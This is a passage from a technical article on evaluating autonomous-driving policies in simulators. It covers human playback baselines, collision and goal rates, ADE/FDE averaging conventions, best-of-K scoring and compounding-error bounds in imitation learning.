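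This cannot explain the last row, which also uses WOMD. At the 0.5% that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found for the recording car, 10,240 runs should produce about 50 contacts. There may be fewer because the simulator loads at most 32 road users per scene, while Waymax has room for 128, so some of the misplaced rectangles may be missing. A playback rate depends on the simulator as well as the data, so evaluators need to measure it in their own simulator.

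### The same rules for the human and the policy

In Nocturne's playback row, the collision rate is 4.9% and the goal rate is 100%, so vehicles that collided must also have counted as reaching their goals. A policy's vehicle, however, disappears when it collides. Under that rule, the playback's goal rate could not have exceeded 95.1%. A policy that copied the human drivers perfectly in the same vehicles would therefore score 95.1% and appear to fall short of the human standard of 100%. This difference hardly matters for Nocturne's reinforcement-learning policy, which reached 71.7%, but it would matter a great deal for current policies, whose goal rates are within a percentage point of 100%.

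Pedestrians and cyclists may create a second mismatch. Vinitsky and colleagues note that the experts ran in scenes that may contain them, while the policies drove in the same scenes without them. If they were present when the simulator checked the playback for collisions, the experts had more obstacles to hit than the policies did.

Copying a reference row from an earlier paper can also make the comparison invalid. The human row in Sisask and colleagues' 2026 table has the same values as Fu and colleagues' 2023 row. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also took their human row from the 2023 paper, but they corrected the IDM traffic before running their own policy, so the human and the policy may have driven among different versions of the surrounding cars. There is little reason not to rerun the playback, since Fu and colleagues report that eight graphics processors can run all 44,000 or so validation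 scenes in less than two minutes.

A fair reference row uses the same scenes, tested vehicles, traffic, contact rule, removal rule and time limit as the policy. If the policy chooses actions from a grid, it makes sense to include playback rows with both exact and rounded actions, because the gap between them shows how much rounding to the grid worsens the results.

### Whether a policy can beat the playback

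It is tempting to read the human row as the best possible result. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues seem to have surpassed it with Gigaflow, a policy that learned entirely by self-play over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. They tested it on 44,097 WOMD scenes in Waymax, with IDM cars as traffic. Sisask and colleagues repeat the result:

| | Off-road rate | Collision rate | ADE | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
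| Human playback | 0.32% | 0.61% | 0 m | at most 99.07% |
| Gigaflow | 0.43% | 0.43% | 5.87 m | 99.16% |

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised the aggregate score. It multiplies the share of scenes without a collision or an off-road event by the distance driven relative to the human, capped at 100%. The human's relative distance is 100% by definition, so only failures can lower the human score. Subtracting both failure rates from 100% gives a human score of 99.07%.

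This subtraction assumes that no scene contained both a collision and an off-road event. Any scene with both would be subtracted twice, making the calculated score too low. The human score is therefore at least 99.07%, and it could be as high as 99.39% if every off-road event happened in a scene that also had a collision. Gigaflow's 99.16% falls inside that range, so the aggregate does not show that it beat the human.

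The separate columns are clearer because they show that Gigaflow collides less often than the playback but leaves the road more often. With this many scenes, neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The lower collision rate does not show that Gigaflow drives more safely than the human. IDM cars change their speed, so they may arrive at a junction earlier or later than the real cars did. Gigaflow can brake for them, as a real driver would, but the playback continues along the recorded path at the recorded speed.

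Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched all 187 of Gigaflow's collisions. They attributed 55.6% to unavoidable behaviour by the IDM cars, such as swerving into the tested car. Another 41.7% were overlaps already present when the run began, usually with a pedestrian. They considered only five collisions to be avoidable and the policy's fault. They were judging their own policy, so an outside reviewer might have found more than five, but the overlaps at the start are hard to dispute.

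In nuPlan, people lose points partly because they really break the rules. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared a replay of the human with PDM-Hybrid, a version of the rule-based PDM planner that uses a neural network to adjust the later part of its path. Both faced replayed traffic, and each component runs from 0 to 100:

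| Component | Human playback | PDM-Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collisions | 99 | 98 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 98 | 100 |
| Driving in the right direction | 99 | 100 |
| Keeping to the speed limit | 97 | 100 |
| Time to a possible collision | 94 | 93 |
| Progress along the route | 99 | 92 |
| Comfort | 99 | 95 |

The planner beats the human on three of the seven metrics. Dauner and colleagues point out that the human drivers often exceed the speed limit and that nuPlan measures progress relative to them. A planner that obeys the limit therefore cannot match their progress in those scenes. No driver can get full marks there for both progress and speed-limit compliance, and the human scores reflect only one of several possible compromises.

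Bronstein and colleagues' results show how an overall success rate can hide a serious weakness. They counted a run as successful if the car followed its assigned route without colliding or leaving the road. In 18,593 segments where the car had more than one possible route, their best imitation policy succeeded 97.05% of the time and the human playback 95.73%. The policy's whole advantage comes from following the route, which it failed to do in 1.90% of segments, compared with 3.97% for the human. But the policy collided in 0.67% of segments (about 125), compared with 0.01% (about two) for the human. The success rate gives these failures equal weight, although a collision is worse than taking a different turn from the one the navigation suggested.

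The gap between the human's score and a trivial policy's score can be as informative as the human's score itself. In *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024), a policy sees a real scene, commits to a path for four seconds and is scored on safety, progress and comfort. Over all scenes in the source data, the human scored 91% and a car that kept its speed and heading scored 79%, so a policy that scored 85% would be only halfway between the two.

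### A perfect human with a poor score

Removing a human driver's errors worsens the score on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC), a common measure of how realistic simulated traffic is. WOSAC runs a policy 32 times in each scene and records nine features for every road user, including speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road. For most features, it builds a histogram of the simulated values and uses it to estimate how probable the real recorded values are. The final score is a weighted average in which collisions and off-road events count for 25% each.

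Even the recording does not score 1 on this measure. Under the 2023 rules, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list scores of 0.722 for the human recordings, 0.619 for Gigaflow, 0.501 for traffic in which nobody moves and 0.155 for random movement. The human score is low because the histograms ignore time. When a car accelerates from a standstill to 10 metres per second, its speeds fall in many bars of the histogram, so each speed gets a low probability even if all 32 runs match the recording exactly. Gigaflow's 0.619 might look mediocre to a reader who didn't know the human score, or good to one who didn't know the score for stationary traffic.

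Cornelisse simulated an error-free human driver by taking the recorded trajectories from 5,000 training scenes and setting every collision and off-road flag to zero, leaving all other features unchanged. This driver scored 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the challenge's leaderboard, because the measure rewards agreement with the log. If a labelling error makes the recorded car appear to hit a parked van, a policy loses points unless it hits the van too.

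For comparison, exact copies of the recordings scored 0.820 and a random policy 0.454, but on a cleaned set of scenes with no collisions or off-road events. The drop from 0.820 to 0.72 therefore reflects the change of scenes as well as the missing errors. If the 4.2% and 16.3% error rates apply here and the score is a plain average over trajectories, mismatched flags would lower the score by only about 0.05. The missing errors do lower it, though, because the error-free human sometimes mismatches the two flags, which an exact copy of the log never does.

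Cornelisse suggests dividing a policy's score by the recording's score in the same scenes. This would make results from different sets of scenes easier to compare, but a policy could still be rewarded for copying errors in the recording. Cornelisse also proposes removing collisions and off-road events from the realism score and treating them as hard limits, which would address this problem.

### Subtracting the playback rate

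If some contacts are artefacts, it seems natural to subtract them. Nocturne's reinforcement-learning policy has a collision rate of 20.3%, and subtracting the playback's 4.9% leaves 15.4%. Fu and colleagues encourage this by describing the human's collision and off-road rates as noise and a lower bound for performance.

The argument works well for overlaps at the start of a run, which no driving can prevent. Gigaflow's Waymax runs had about 78 of these, or 0.18% of all scenes. The human starts in the same place, so the same overlaps should account for nearly a third of the playback's 0.61% collision rate, and it would be fair to remove them from both rows.

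Subtracting the expert's collision rate from the policy's fails for artefacts that depend on the path. A policy that keeps further from the parked cars may never touch the rectangle that the human's recorded path clipped, so subtraction removes a collision that the policy did not have. For Gigaflow, subtraction gives an impossible negative collision rate (0.43% minus 0.61%). Phantom objects can also affect a policy more than a recording. A policy may swerve to avoid a car that appears out of nowhere and hit something else, while expert playback stays on the recorded path.

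A little arithmetic shows what subtraction can establish. Suppose that the policy fails for a share $q$ of the vehicles and the playback for a share $p$ of the same vehicles. The share $u$ for which the policy fails and the playback does not then lies within these limits, as long as the two rates add up to less than 100%:

$$\max(0,\; q-p) \;\le\; u \;\le\; q$$

In Nocturne, $u$ would be between 15.4% and 20.3%. Subtraction gives the lowest value, 15.4%, which is correct only if the policy also fails in every case where the playback does. The range assumes that both rows cover the same vehicles. If the playback row includes the 5% that Vinitsky and colleagues withheld from their policies, subtraction removes errors that never affected the policies.

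Subtracting the playback collision rate also changes the ratio between policies' collision rates. In Nocturne, behaviour cloning had a collision rate of 38.2%, 1.9 times that of the reinforcement-learning policy. Subtracting 4.9 points from both raises the ratio to 2.2 but leaves the difference at 17.9 points, so the difference is safer to quote when the playback rate is uncertain.

Some evaluators instead drop the scenes in which the human does badly. For NAVSIM's standard test set, Dauner and colleagues removed every scene where the human scored below 80%, reasoning that the labels there are probably wrong or no acceptable solution exists. They also removed scenes where a car with constant speed and heading scored above 80%. The human average rose from 91% to 95%, and the constant-speed car's average fell from 79% to 22%. A filter like this treats all policies equally and needs no correction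 afterwards. However, it may also discard scenes in which the human really came close to an accident, which are among the most useful for testing.

Evaluators who have both sets of results can match them vehicle by vehicle instead of guessing. They can then count the cases where both the policy and the playback failed, where only the policy failed, and where only the playback failed. The policy-only failures give $u$ directly and are the most worth watching on video. The shared failures suggest errors in the data, although a policy can make a real mistake in a scene that has a bad label. Publishing these counts next to the uncorrected collision rate lets readers see how much of it the recording might explain.

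## Computing ADE and FDE

ADE and FDE are simple to calculate, but papers differ in how they treat gaps in the recording, crashed vehicles and repeated runs. The same driving can have an ADE of 1 metre under one set of rules and more than 20 metres under another.

### The formulas for one vehicle

At time step $t$, vehicle $i$ is at position $p_{i,t}$ in the simulation and at $q_{i,t}$ in the log. Both positions usually refer to the centre of the vehicle. The displacement is the straight-line distance between them:

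$$d_{i,t} = \lVert p_{i,t} - q_{i,t} \rVert$$

Because the log has gaps, the formulas need a validity mask $m_{i,t}$, which is 1 when the log contains a measured position and 0 when it does not:

$$\text{ADE}_i = \frac{\sum_t m_{i,t}\, d_{i,t}}{\sum_t m_{i,t}} \qquad\qquad \text{FDE}_i = d_{i,T_i}$$

Here $T_i$ is the last time step at which the mask is 1. Without the mask, missing positions can greatly inflate the error. If a data file stores them as zeros and the scene lies a kilometre from the map's origin, a single missing step out of 80 adds about 12.5 metres to the vehicle's ADE.

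The sums should cover only the steps that the policy drove. Including Nocturne's ten warm-up steps, where the error is zero, would lower every ADE by a ninth.

FDE uses only the last valid step, so an error in that recorded position affects it in full, whereas ADE spreads the same error over all the valid steps. The last valid step also comes at different times for different vehicles. If the sensors stopped detecting a car after three seconds, its FDE is the error at three seconds, and an average over all vehicles mixes it with errors at eight seconds.

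Neither ADE nor FDE measures heading. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse. If it reversed along the human's path at the human's speed, its ADE and FDE would both be zero.

### Averaging over vehicles and scenes

A results table needs one number for thousands of vehicles, and there are at least three ways to get it. The evaluator can average the ADEs of all $N$ vehicles, average within each of the $S$ scenes first, or pool all the time steps:

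$$\text{by vehicle:}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \text{ADE}_i$$

$$\text{by scene:}\quad \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i \in s} \text{ADE}_i$$

$$\text{by time step:}\quad \frac{\sum_i\sum_t m_{i,t}\, d_{i,t}}{\sum_i\sum_t m_{i,t}}$$

$N_s$ is the number of tested vehicles in scene $s$. Suppose that one scene has a single vehicle, visible to the sensors for all 80 steps, with an ADE of 6 metres. Another scene has four vehicles, each visible for 40 steps and each with an ADE of 1 metre. The average ADE is 2.0 metres if every vehicle has equal weight, 2.7 metres if every time step does, and 3.5 metres if every scene does.

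Averaging by vehicle, averaging by scene and pooling all time steps are all legitimate, but they weight the data differently. Averaging by vehicle gives more weight to busy scenes, and pooling time steps gives more weight to vehicles that stayed in view, which tend to be near the recording car. When the policy drives only one car per scene, the averages by vehicle and by scene are the same.

A mean can also hide how the errors are spread. If 95 cars are 1 metre off and five are 41 metres off, the mean is 3 metres, although no car has that error. Reporting the median as well, which here is 1 metre, would reveal the skew.

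### Three eight-second examples

Each of the following cars drives for 80 steps of a tenth of a second, and the log is valid throughout.

The first car follows the human's path but is always 1 metre per second too fast. Its displacement is 0.1 metres after one step, 0.2 metres after two and 8 metres at the end, and the average over all steps is 4.05 metres. This error may be harmless on an empty road.

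The second car drives one lane over, 3.5 metres to the side, so its ADE and FDE are both about 3.5 metres. Both are exactly 3.5 metres if the car starts in that lane. If it starts at the recorded position and moves over steadily in two seconds, its ADE is 3.1 metres. The values are the same whether the lane is free and runs in the same direction or carries oncoming traffic.

The third car copies the human perfectly for seven seconds. In the last second the human brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the car does not. After $\tau$ seconds without braking it is $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4\tau^2$ metres too far forward. The displacements over the last ten steps run from 0.02 to 2 metres and add up to 7.7 metres, which gives an ADE of 0.10 metres over 80 steps. The car has hit the vehicle in front if the human ended up less than 2 metres behind that vehicle.

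| Car | ADE | FDE | FDE divided by ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s too fast | 4.05 m | 8.0 m | 2.0 |
| One lane over | 3.5 m | 3.5 m | 1.0 |
| Misses the last second of braking | 0.10 m | 2.0 m | 21 |

The car that crashes has about one-fortieth the ADE of the one that may be harmless. Its ADE also equals the 0.10 metres that the human's own actions, after rounding, produced in Cornelisse and colleagues' simulator, so ADE alone is not enough to distinguish this crash from rounding error.

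The ratio in the last column roughly indicates how an error developed. A constant offset gives 1, a constant speed error gives about 2, and a constant acceleration error, which makes displacement grow with the square of time, gives about 3. In Nocturne, the ratio was 2.0 for the reinforcement-learning policy and 1.6 for behaviour cloning. These are ratios of averages over many vehicles, so they cannot show how any single vehicle's error developed.

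Some papers report the largest displacement during the run instead of the final one. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) tested imitation policies in the Waymax simulator and found that behaviour cloning was 3.8 metres from the log on average and 11.0 metres away at its furthest point. These figures describe the same runs but differ almost threefold, so a table labelled only "log divergence" is ambiguous.

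### The best of several runs

Many policies draw their actions at random from a set of probabilities, so two runs through the same scene differ. Researchers who forecast traffic often take $K$ runs and keep the one closest to the log:

$$\text{minADE}_{K,i} = \min_{k=1,\dots,K} \text{ADE}_i^{(k)}$$

Scoring only the best of several predictions makes sense for forecasting. A driver at a junction could have turned either way, but the log shows only one turn, so a forecaster that lists several possibilities deserves some credit if one of them is right. But a car can drive only one path, which is why Nachkov, Paudel and colleagues (2025), in *Dream to Drive*, call the practice unrealistic for a driving policy.

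Suppose that the human turned left, and that a policy turns left or right with equal probability. Its ADE is 1 metre when it goes left and 15 metres when it goes right, so a single run averages 8 metres. Its minADE over six runs, which is the lowest ADE among them, averages 1.2 metres because all six rarely turn right. A second policy always turns left with an ADE of 3 metres, so its minADE is also 3 metres. The second policy therefore has a lower average ADE than the first but a higher minADE.

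Taking the best of several runs reduces the error more when a policy varies more between runs. For Nachkov and colleagues' policy the reduction was small, from 1.81 metres for one run to 1.74 metres for the best of 32. They explain that their policy is confident, so the actions it considers are similar.

A single-run error can be usefully compared with a best-of-many error if the single-run error is lower. Nachkov and colleagues report a single-run error of 1.81 metres, while an older method achieved 2.01 metres with the best of 32 runs. The older method's single-run average cannot be lower than its best-of-32 score, so the newer policy has the lower single-run error. If the older method's best-of-32 score had been lower, the comparison would not have shown which method was better on single runs.

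The same caution applies to the other measures in a best-of-$K$ table. If an evaluator takes the minimum separately for each measure, the ADE may come from one run and the collision result from another, so the row may not match any single run.

Information about the human's destination affects ADE far more than $K$ does in these experiments. Without any route information, Nachkov and colleagues' policy had a single-run ADE of 2.32 metres. Giving it the heading towards a later point on the human's path lowered this to 1.75 metres, and giving it the human's last recorded position lowered it to 0.60 metres. The last position shows how far the human travelled as well as the direction, and therefore the average speed. Vinitsky and colleagues warn against comparing Nocturne's displacement errors with those of forecasting models, which often do not receive a goal.

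### Why errors grow in closed loop

Displacement error grows partly because small errors accumulate. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with its heading one degree off moves 1.7 centimetres sideways in a tenth of a second. The error never exceeds 1.7 centimetres in an open-loop test, but in closed loop it reaches 1.4 metres after eight seconds.

*Compounding error* is worse because the mistakes become larger. An imitation policy learns only from situations that human drivers encountered. If those drivers kept to the middle of the lane, the recordings contain few examples of returning from its edge. A policy that drifts there is therefore more likely to choose badly and end up somewhere even less familiar.

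In a June 2026 study, Cornelisse and colleagues trained small imitation policies that did much better in open-loop tests than in closed-loop ones. With 30 minutes of human data, the policy's open-loop action was within five grid steps of the human's 87.3% of the time. In closed loop, among replayed traffic, it reached the goal without a collision or leaving the road in only 37% of runs. With 30 hours of data, the open-loop figure rose less than 8 points, to 94.9%, while the closed-loop success rate rose almost 30 points, to 67%.

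Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad this can get. Consider a run of $T$ steps in which each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in situations from the expert's own driving. If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's, then:

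$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The square arises because, in the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first mistake and every remaining step costs 1. The chance of making that first mistake is about $\epsilon$ at each step, and on average about $T/2$ steps remain when it happens. Summed over $T$ steps, the expected extra cost is about $\tfrac{1}{2}T^2\epsilon$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the cost does grow with the square of $T$ in some problems.

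The same paper gives a bound that can be linear in $T$, under different assumptions. Let $\epsilon'$ be the probability of a wrong action in the situations that the policy itself gets into. Suppose also that one wrong action, followed by expert driving for the rest of the run, adds at most $u$ to the total cost. Then:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon'$$

If an expert could correct any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. An expert can quickly correct a drift within an empty lane, but not a drift into the path of a lorry. If $u$ is as large as $T$, the bound is quadratic in $T$ again.

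For an 80-step run and an error probability of 0.1%, the quadratic bound allows an extra cost of 6.4, and the linear bound with $u=2$ allows 0.16. The quadratic bound provides very little information about less accurate policies. With the 1 to 3% error of Cornelisse and Vinitsky's behaviour-cloning policy, it is 64 to 192, although the total cost over 80 steps cannot exceed 80. The theorem explains why long runs are harder, but it does not predict an ADE in metres.

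Ross and colleagues use a method called DAgger to make $\epsilon'$ small. They let the policy drive, ask the expert what to do in each situation it reaches, add the answers to the training data and train again. DAgger cannot be applied directly to recorded traffic, because the log does not show what the driver would have done half a metre further left.

One substitute is to disturb the recorded trajectories during training, so that the training data includes examples of recovery. Kothari and colleagues tried this in DriverGym, where the training scenes average about 25 seconds. In closed-loop tests, plain behaviour cloning had an ADE of 32.4 metres and an FDE of 74.5 metres. With disturbed trajectories, these fell to 13.4 and 25.5 metres.

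*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that behaviour cloning can achieve linear rather than quadratic growth in error with run length, without further queries to the expert. The policy must train on the logarithmic loss, which is higher when the policy gives less probability to the expert's action. The expert must always act the same way in the same situation, and the expert's policy must be among those the learner can choose from. If the total error in a run also has a fixed ceiling, the bound does not grow with run length. A collision counted only once per run has such a ceiling, but displacement can keep growing.

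Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a much more negative result for actions that can take any value, such as a steering angle. They constructed problems in which small disturbances die out by themselves and the expert drives smoothly, yet a smooth, deterministic imitator's closed-loop error exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. Sufficiently varied expert data avoids this. Action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions before observing again, also helped in their simulations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites this result as motivation for studying such remedies.

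Neither theory fully fits driving policies. Many policies choose from a grid of actions, as in the more hopeful theory, but they cannot copy the human's continuous actions exactly. The human also had information that the policy lacks. Grislain and colleagues give the example of a driver who reacts to a honk, which a car without microphones cannot hear. This *imitation gap* causes errors that more recordings of the same kind would not remove.

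### Time steps after a crash

A vehicle that crashes early has less time to drift away from the log. If the evaluator averages only over the steps before the crash, the policy gets a lower ADE for failing. In the formula, this amounts to a second mask $a_{i,t}$, which is 1 while the vehicle is still in the simulation:

$$\text{ADE}^{\text{alive}}_i = \frac{\sum_t m_{i,t}\, a_{i,t}\, d_{i,t}}{\sum_t m_{i,t}\, a_{i,t}}$$

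Suppose that the human drives at a steady 10 metres per second, and the policy drives the same path at 11 and hits something after two seconds. Its errors then depend on what the simulator does next:

| Rule after the crash | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle disappears and later steps do not count | 1.05 m | 2 m |
| The vehicle drives on as if nothing had happened | 4.05 m | 8 m |
| The vehicle stops where it crashed | 21.7 m | 58 m |

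The first rule makes the crashing policy look almost four times as close to the human as one that drove at the same speed without crashing. Stopping the vehicle penalises the crash heavily, but the penalty depends mostly on the human's speed. A crash in a car park might add 5 metres to the error, while an equally serious mistake on a main road might add 100 metres.

Vinitsky and colleagues chose the second rule for Nocturne to match earlier papers. It measures all policies over the same number of steps, so none can lower its error by failing early. However, some of the measured driving is physically impossible, because a car that hits another continues through it.

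Cornelisse and colleagues' June 2026 study averages displacement error over the steps at which the vehicle is alive and the log is valid. Vehicles disappear when they crash or reach their goals. The two policies compared on displacement error crash too rarely to affect the averages much, but arrivals matter more because one policy reaches its goals much sooner than the other.

Removing vehicles on arrival probably distorts the ADE less than removing them after crashes. If a fast car waited at its goal for the human to catch up, its lead would grow until it arrived and then shrink to zero. At constant speeds, the average lead is half the maximum in both phases, so leaving out the second phase does not change the ADE. Including it would, however, reduce the FDE from the maximum lead to no more than the goal tolerance.

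### Distance along and across the path

An ADE of 14 metres could mean that a car took the wrong road, or that it took the right one too fast. To separate the two, Cornelisse and colleagues find the recorded position nearest to the simulated car, whatever the time at which the human was there:

$$k^*(t) = \arg\min_k \lVert p_t - q_k \rVert$$

The *lateral deviation* is the distance to that position:

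$$\ell_t = \lVert p_t - q_{k^*(t)} \rVert$$

The *longitudinal deviation* is how far ahead of the human the car is, measured along the human's path. If $s_k$ is the distance the human had driven by step $k$, then:

$$r_t = s_{k^*(t)} - s_t$$

A positive value means the car is ahead, and a negative value means it is behind. The study reports the averages of $\ell_t$ and $|r_t|$.

The displacement cannot be calculated from these two numbers with Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose the human is 10 metres short of a sharp right-angled corner and the car is on the same path, 10 metres past it. The longitudinal deviation is 20 metres and the lateral deviation is zero, but the straight-line displacement is 14.1 metres. In general, the displacement is at most $\ell_t + |r_t|$.

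Another method splits the displacement into parts along and across the human's heading at that moment. These parts do form a right-angled triangle with the displacement. But in the corner example it gives 10 metres along and 10 across, as though the car had left the human's route, so the path-based split is better for separating speed from route.

The path-based split also has small flaws. It uses the nearest recorded position instead of the nearest point on the line between positions. At 15 metres per second, recorded positions are 1.5 metres apart, so a car exactly on the path can appear to be up to 0.75 metres to the side. The split also reports lateral deviation for a car that drives past the end of the recording, even if it continues straight.

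Cornelisse and colleagues used the split to compare plain self-play with self-play regularised by 30 minutes of human data. The policy drove the recording car in replayed traffic:

| Policy | Along the path | Across the path | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no human data | 13.3 m | 2.4 m | 14.1 m |
| Self-play with human data | 5.6 m | 1.3 m | 5.9 m |

The published table labels these columns "interactive", but its caption and its at-fault collision rates match the set of 10,000 random scenes.

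For both policies, most of the displacement is along the path. Plain self-play mostly takes the human's route but is far from where the human was at the same moment. The averages use absolute values, so they do not show whether it was ahead or behind, but its much shorter drives suggest it was usually ahead.

A rough calculation suggests that speed accounts for most of the difference between the policies. If both drive at steady speeds, and the human reaches the goal in nine seconds while plain self-play takes its average of 3.8, the policy's average lead is 29% of the route. A lead of 13.3 metres then implies a route of about 46 metres, which is plausible for city driving. On the same route, the regularised policy, which takes 6.4 seconds, would have an average lead of 6.7 metres, close to the measured 5.6.

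Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the hurry to how reinforcement learning discounts future rewards. Their training discounts a reward by 1% for every step of delay, so reaching the goal is worth 0.68 points after 38 steps and only 0.53 after 64. The human data partly offsets this incentive, but a policy that reaches the goal in 6.4 seconds is still faster than most of the people it is compared with, if their recordings last the full nine seconds.

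The lateral figures are harder to interpret. Cornelisse and colleagues say that the lateral gap usually comes from the plain self-play policy swerving around replayed vehicles. Human data reduced this gap by 47%, compared with 58% for the gap along the path, so the regularised policy is closer to the human in both route and timing. But an average of 1.3 metres could come from a car that is always 1.3 metres to one side, or from one that spends a little over a third of the run in the next lane and the rest on the human's path. Plotting $\ell_t$ for individual runs would distinguish these cases.

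The same kind of split helps to explain a result in DriverGym, where Kothari and colleagues also trained a policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for staying close to the log. Its FDE was 46.4 metres, against 25.5 for behaviour cloning with disturbed trajectories. But the two policies strayed more than 4 metres from the nearest point of the human's path in similar numbers of the 100 test scenes, about 13 and 10, so much of the extra displacement was probably along the path. The reinforcement-learning policy also had by far the most rear collisions, which Kothari and colleagues attribute to passive driving, so it was probably falling behind the human.

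## Counting goals reached

A car can follow the human's route exactly and still have a large ADE because it drives faster. The goal rate measures only whether the car gets to the place where the human's recording ended, regardless of the route and most of the timing. Researchers differ on how close the car must get, whether its speed matters, how long it has and whether it may hit something on the way.

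### What counts as an arrival

The goal of vehicle $i$ is $q_{i,T_i}$, the human's last valid recorded position. The vehicle reaches it if, at some time step $t$ before the deadline, three conditions hold together:

$$\lVert p_{i,t} - q_{i,T_i} \rVert \le r \qquad |v_{i,t} - v_i^*| \le \delta_v \qquad |\theta_{i,t} - \theta_i^*| \le \delta_\theta$$

Here $v_{i,t}$ and $\theta_{i,t}$ are the car's speed and heading, and $v_i^*$ and $\theta_i^*$ are the human driver's speed and heading at the last valid step. The goal rate is the share of tested vehicles that meet all three conditions.

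In Nocturne, Vinitsky and colleagues set $r$ to 1 metre, $\delta_v$ to 1 metre per second and $\delta_\theta$ to 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees. The deadline is 8 seconds after the policy takes over. In their 2025 self-play study, Cornelisse and colleagues dropped the speed and heading conditions and widened the radius to 2 metres.

Suppose the human braked for a queue and had slowed to 2 metres per second when the recording ended, but the policy doesn't brake and crosses the same spot at 20 metres per second. The car has reached its goal under the 2-metre rule, so the simulator removes it before it can hit the queue. It hasn't reached its goal under Nocturne's rule, because it is travelling 18 metres per second faster than the human was, so it stays in the scene. If the human had also been driving at 20 metres per second, the car would have reached its goal under both rules.

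At that speed the car moves 2 metres per time step, the full width of Nocturne's goal circle. If it passes half a metre to one side of the centre, only 1.73 metres of its path lie inside the circle. A simulator that checks positions only at time steps would miss the arrival about 13% of the time, even if speed and heading were right. A 2-metre radius avoids this problem.

The radius also determines which vehicles count as starting at their goals. *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a 3-metre radius and discards every vehicle that starts that close to its goal.

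### Training without the target speed

One would expect a looser rule to raise the goal rate. Vinitsky and colleagues tested this by training their reinforcement-learning policy again without the target speed, and the goal rate fell:

| Policy | Goal rate | Collision rate | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPO with target speed | 71.7% | 20.3% | 3.1 m | 6.1 m |
| APPO without target speed | 64.9% | 29.3% | 4.3 m | 12.6 m |
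| Behaviour cloning | 25.3% | 38.2% | 5.6 m | 9.2 m |

The new policy's goal rate fell by 6.8 points even though its arrivals were counted under a looser rule. Under the original rule, its goal rate would have been no higher and probably lower. If no vehicle counts as both a collision and an arrival, the share of vehicles that neither collided nor arrived fell from 8.0% to 5.8%, so the missing arrivals became collisions rather than time-outs.

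Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the target speed served as a hint. In some scenes, a car may be able to get through just by steadily changing its speed from the current value to the target.

Without the target speed, the APPO policy has a worse FDE than behaviour cloning, although the cloned policy reaches only a quarter of its goals. Much of the gap probably comes from cars that overshoot their goals, since they can end up farther from the human's position at the last time step than a cloned car that stalled halfway. The APPO policy still has the lower ADE, which is consistent with its error arising mostly at the end of the run.

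### Knowing where the human ended up

The goal in these tests specifies where the car will be in eight seconds, which depends partly on traffic that the policy has not yet met. A real car's navigation system provides only a destination and a list of turns. If the goal is 15 metres ahead with a target speed of zero, the policy can infer that it should stop there before it sees any reason to. Vinitsky and colleagues note that using Nocturne policies to predict real drivers would first require a way to infer the goals from the first second of driving.

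The goal rate compares policies fairly only when they receive the same information. In their June 2026 study, Cornelisse and colleagues ran SMART, the imitation model, in 10,000 random scenes with replayed traffic. It reached the goal without colliding or leaving the road in 65.4% of runs, compared with 96.8% for self-play with 30 minutes of human data. SMART's collision and off-road rates add up to only 5.5%, so in roughly 29% of runs it drove without incident but did not reach the goal. SMART was built to predict traffic and normally receives no destination, so in some of those runs it may have driven sensibly to a different place.

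Some goals are odd even when the policy is given them. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a car that has to come to a full stop in the middle of a highway. The human driver stopped there, often behind a queue that the recording car's sensors could not see. The simulation leaves out that queue, so a policy that sensibly drives on at the speed of the road fails. The position-only rule avoids this problem because the car can pass through the goal without stopping, but it also counts the goal as reached when a car doesn't stop for a queue that does exist, as in the example above.

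These odd goals are at least reachable, unlike those behind a wrongly mapped road edge. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that other goals may be unreachable under their rules, since a human driver had more than one second of context and could sometimes see further than 80 metres. They compare this to label noise, which lowers the best possible score but still allows a valid comparison between policies.

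### Deadlines and rushing

The deadline is meant to stop policies from creeping to their goals, but its strictness varies from car to car. Suppose a human drives at a steady 10 metres per second and stays in view for all eight seconds. The goal is 80 metres away, and with a 1-metre tolerance the policy can be only about 1% slower than the human. If the sensors lose the same human after three seconds, the goal is 30 metres away but the policy still has eight seconds, so it can arrive in time at little more than a third of the human's speed.

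A tight deadline can also cause collisions. In the worst failures of their 2025 policy, Cornelisse and colleagues found that cars with distant goals tried to squeeze past other vehicles and through narrow lanes, where a human could have arrived a second later instead. These cars collided and left the road more often than cars with nearer goals.

No rule penalises a car for arriving early. In the June 2026 study, cars trained by plain self-play finished their drives in 38 steps on average, while those trained by self-play with human data took 64, yet both almost always reached their goals. Human drivers, by contrast, want to arrive on time but do not try to get there as fast as possible, according to Cornelisse and colleagues.

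A more reckless driver can have a higher goal rate. Distelzweig and colleagues had one network drive aggressively, normally or cautiously among IDM cars on Interactive1k. The aggressive version reached the most goals and the cautious one the fewest, in line with their target speeds. The aggressive version also had the most collisions and the least comfortable ride, but the cautious version collided slightly more often than the normal one.

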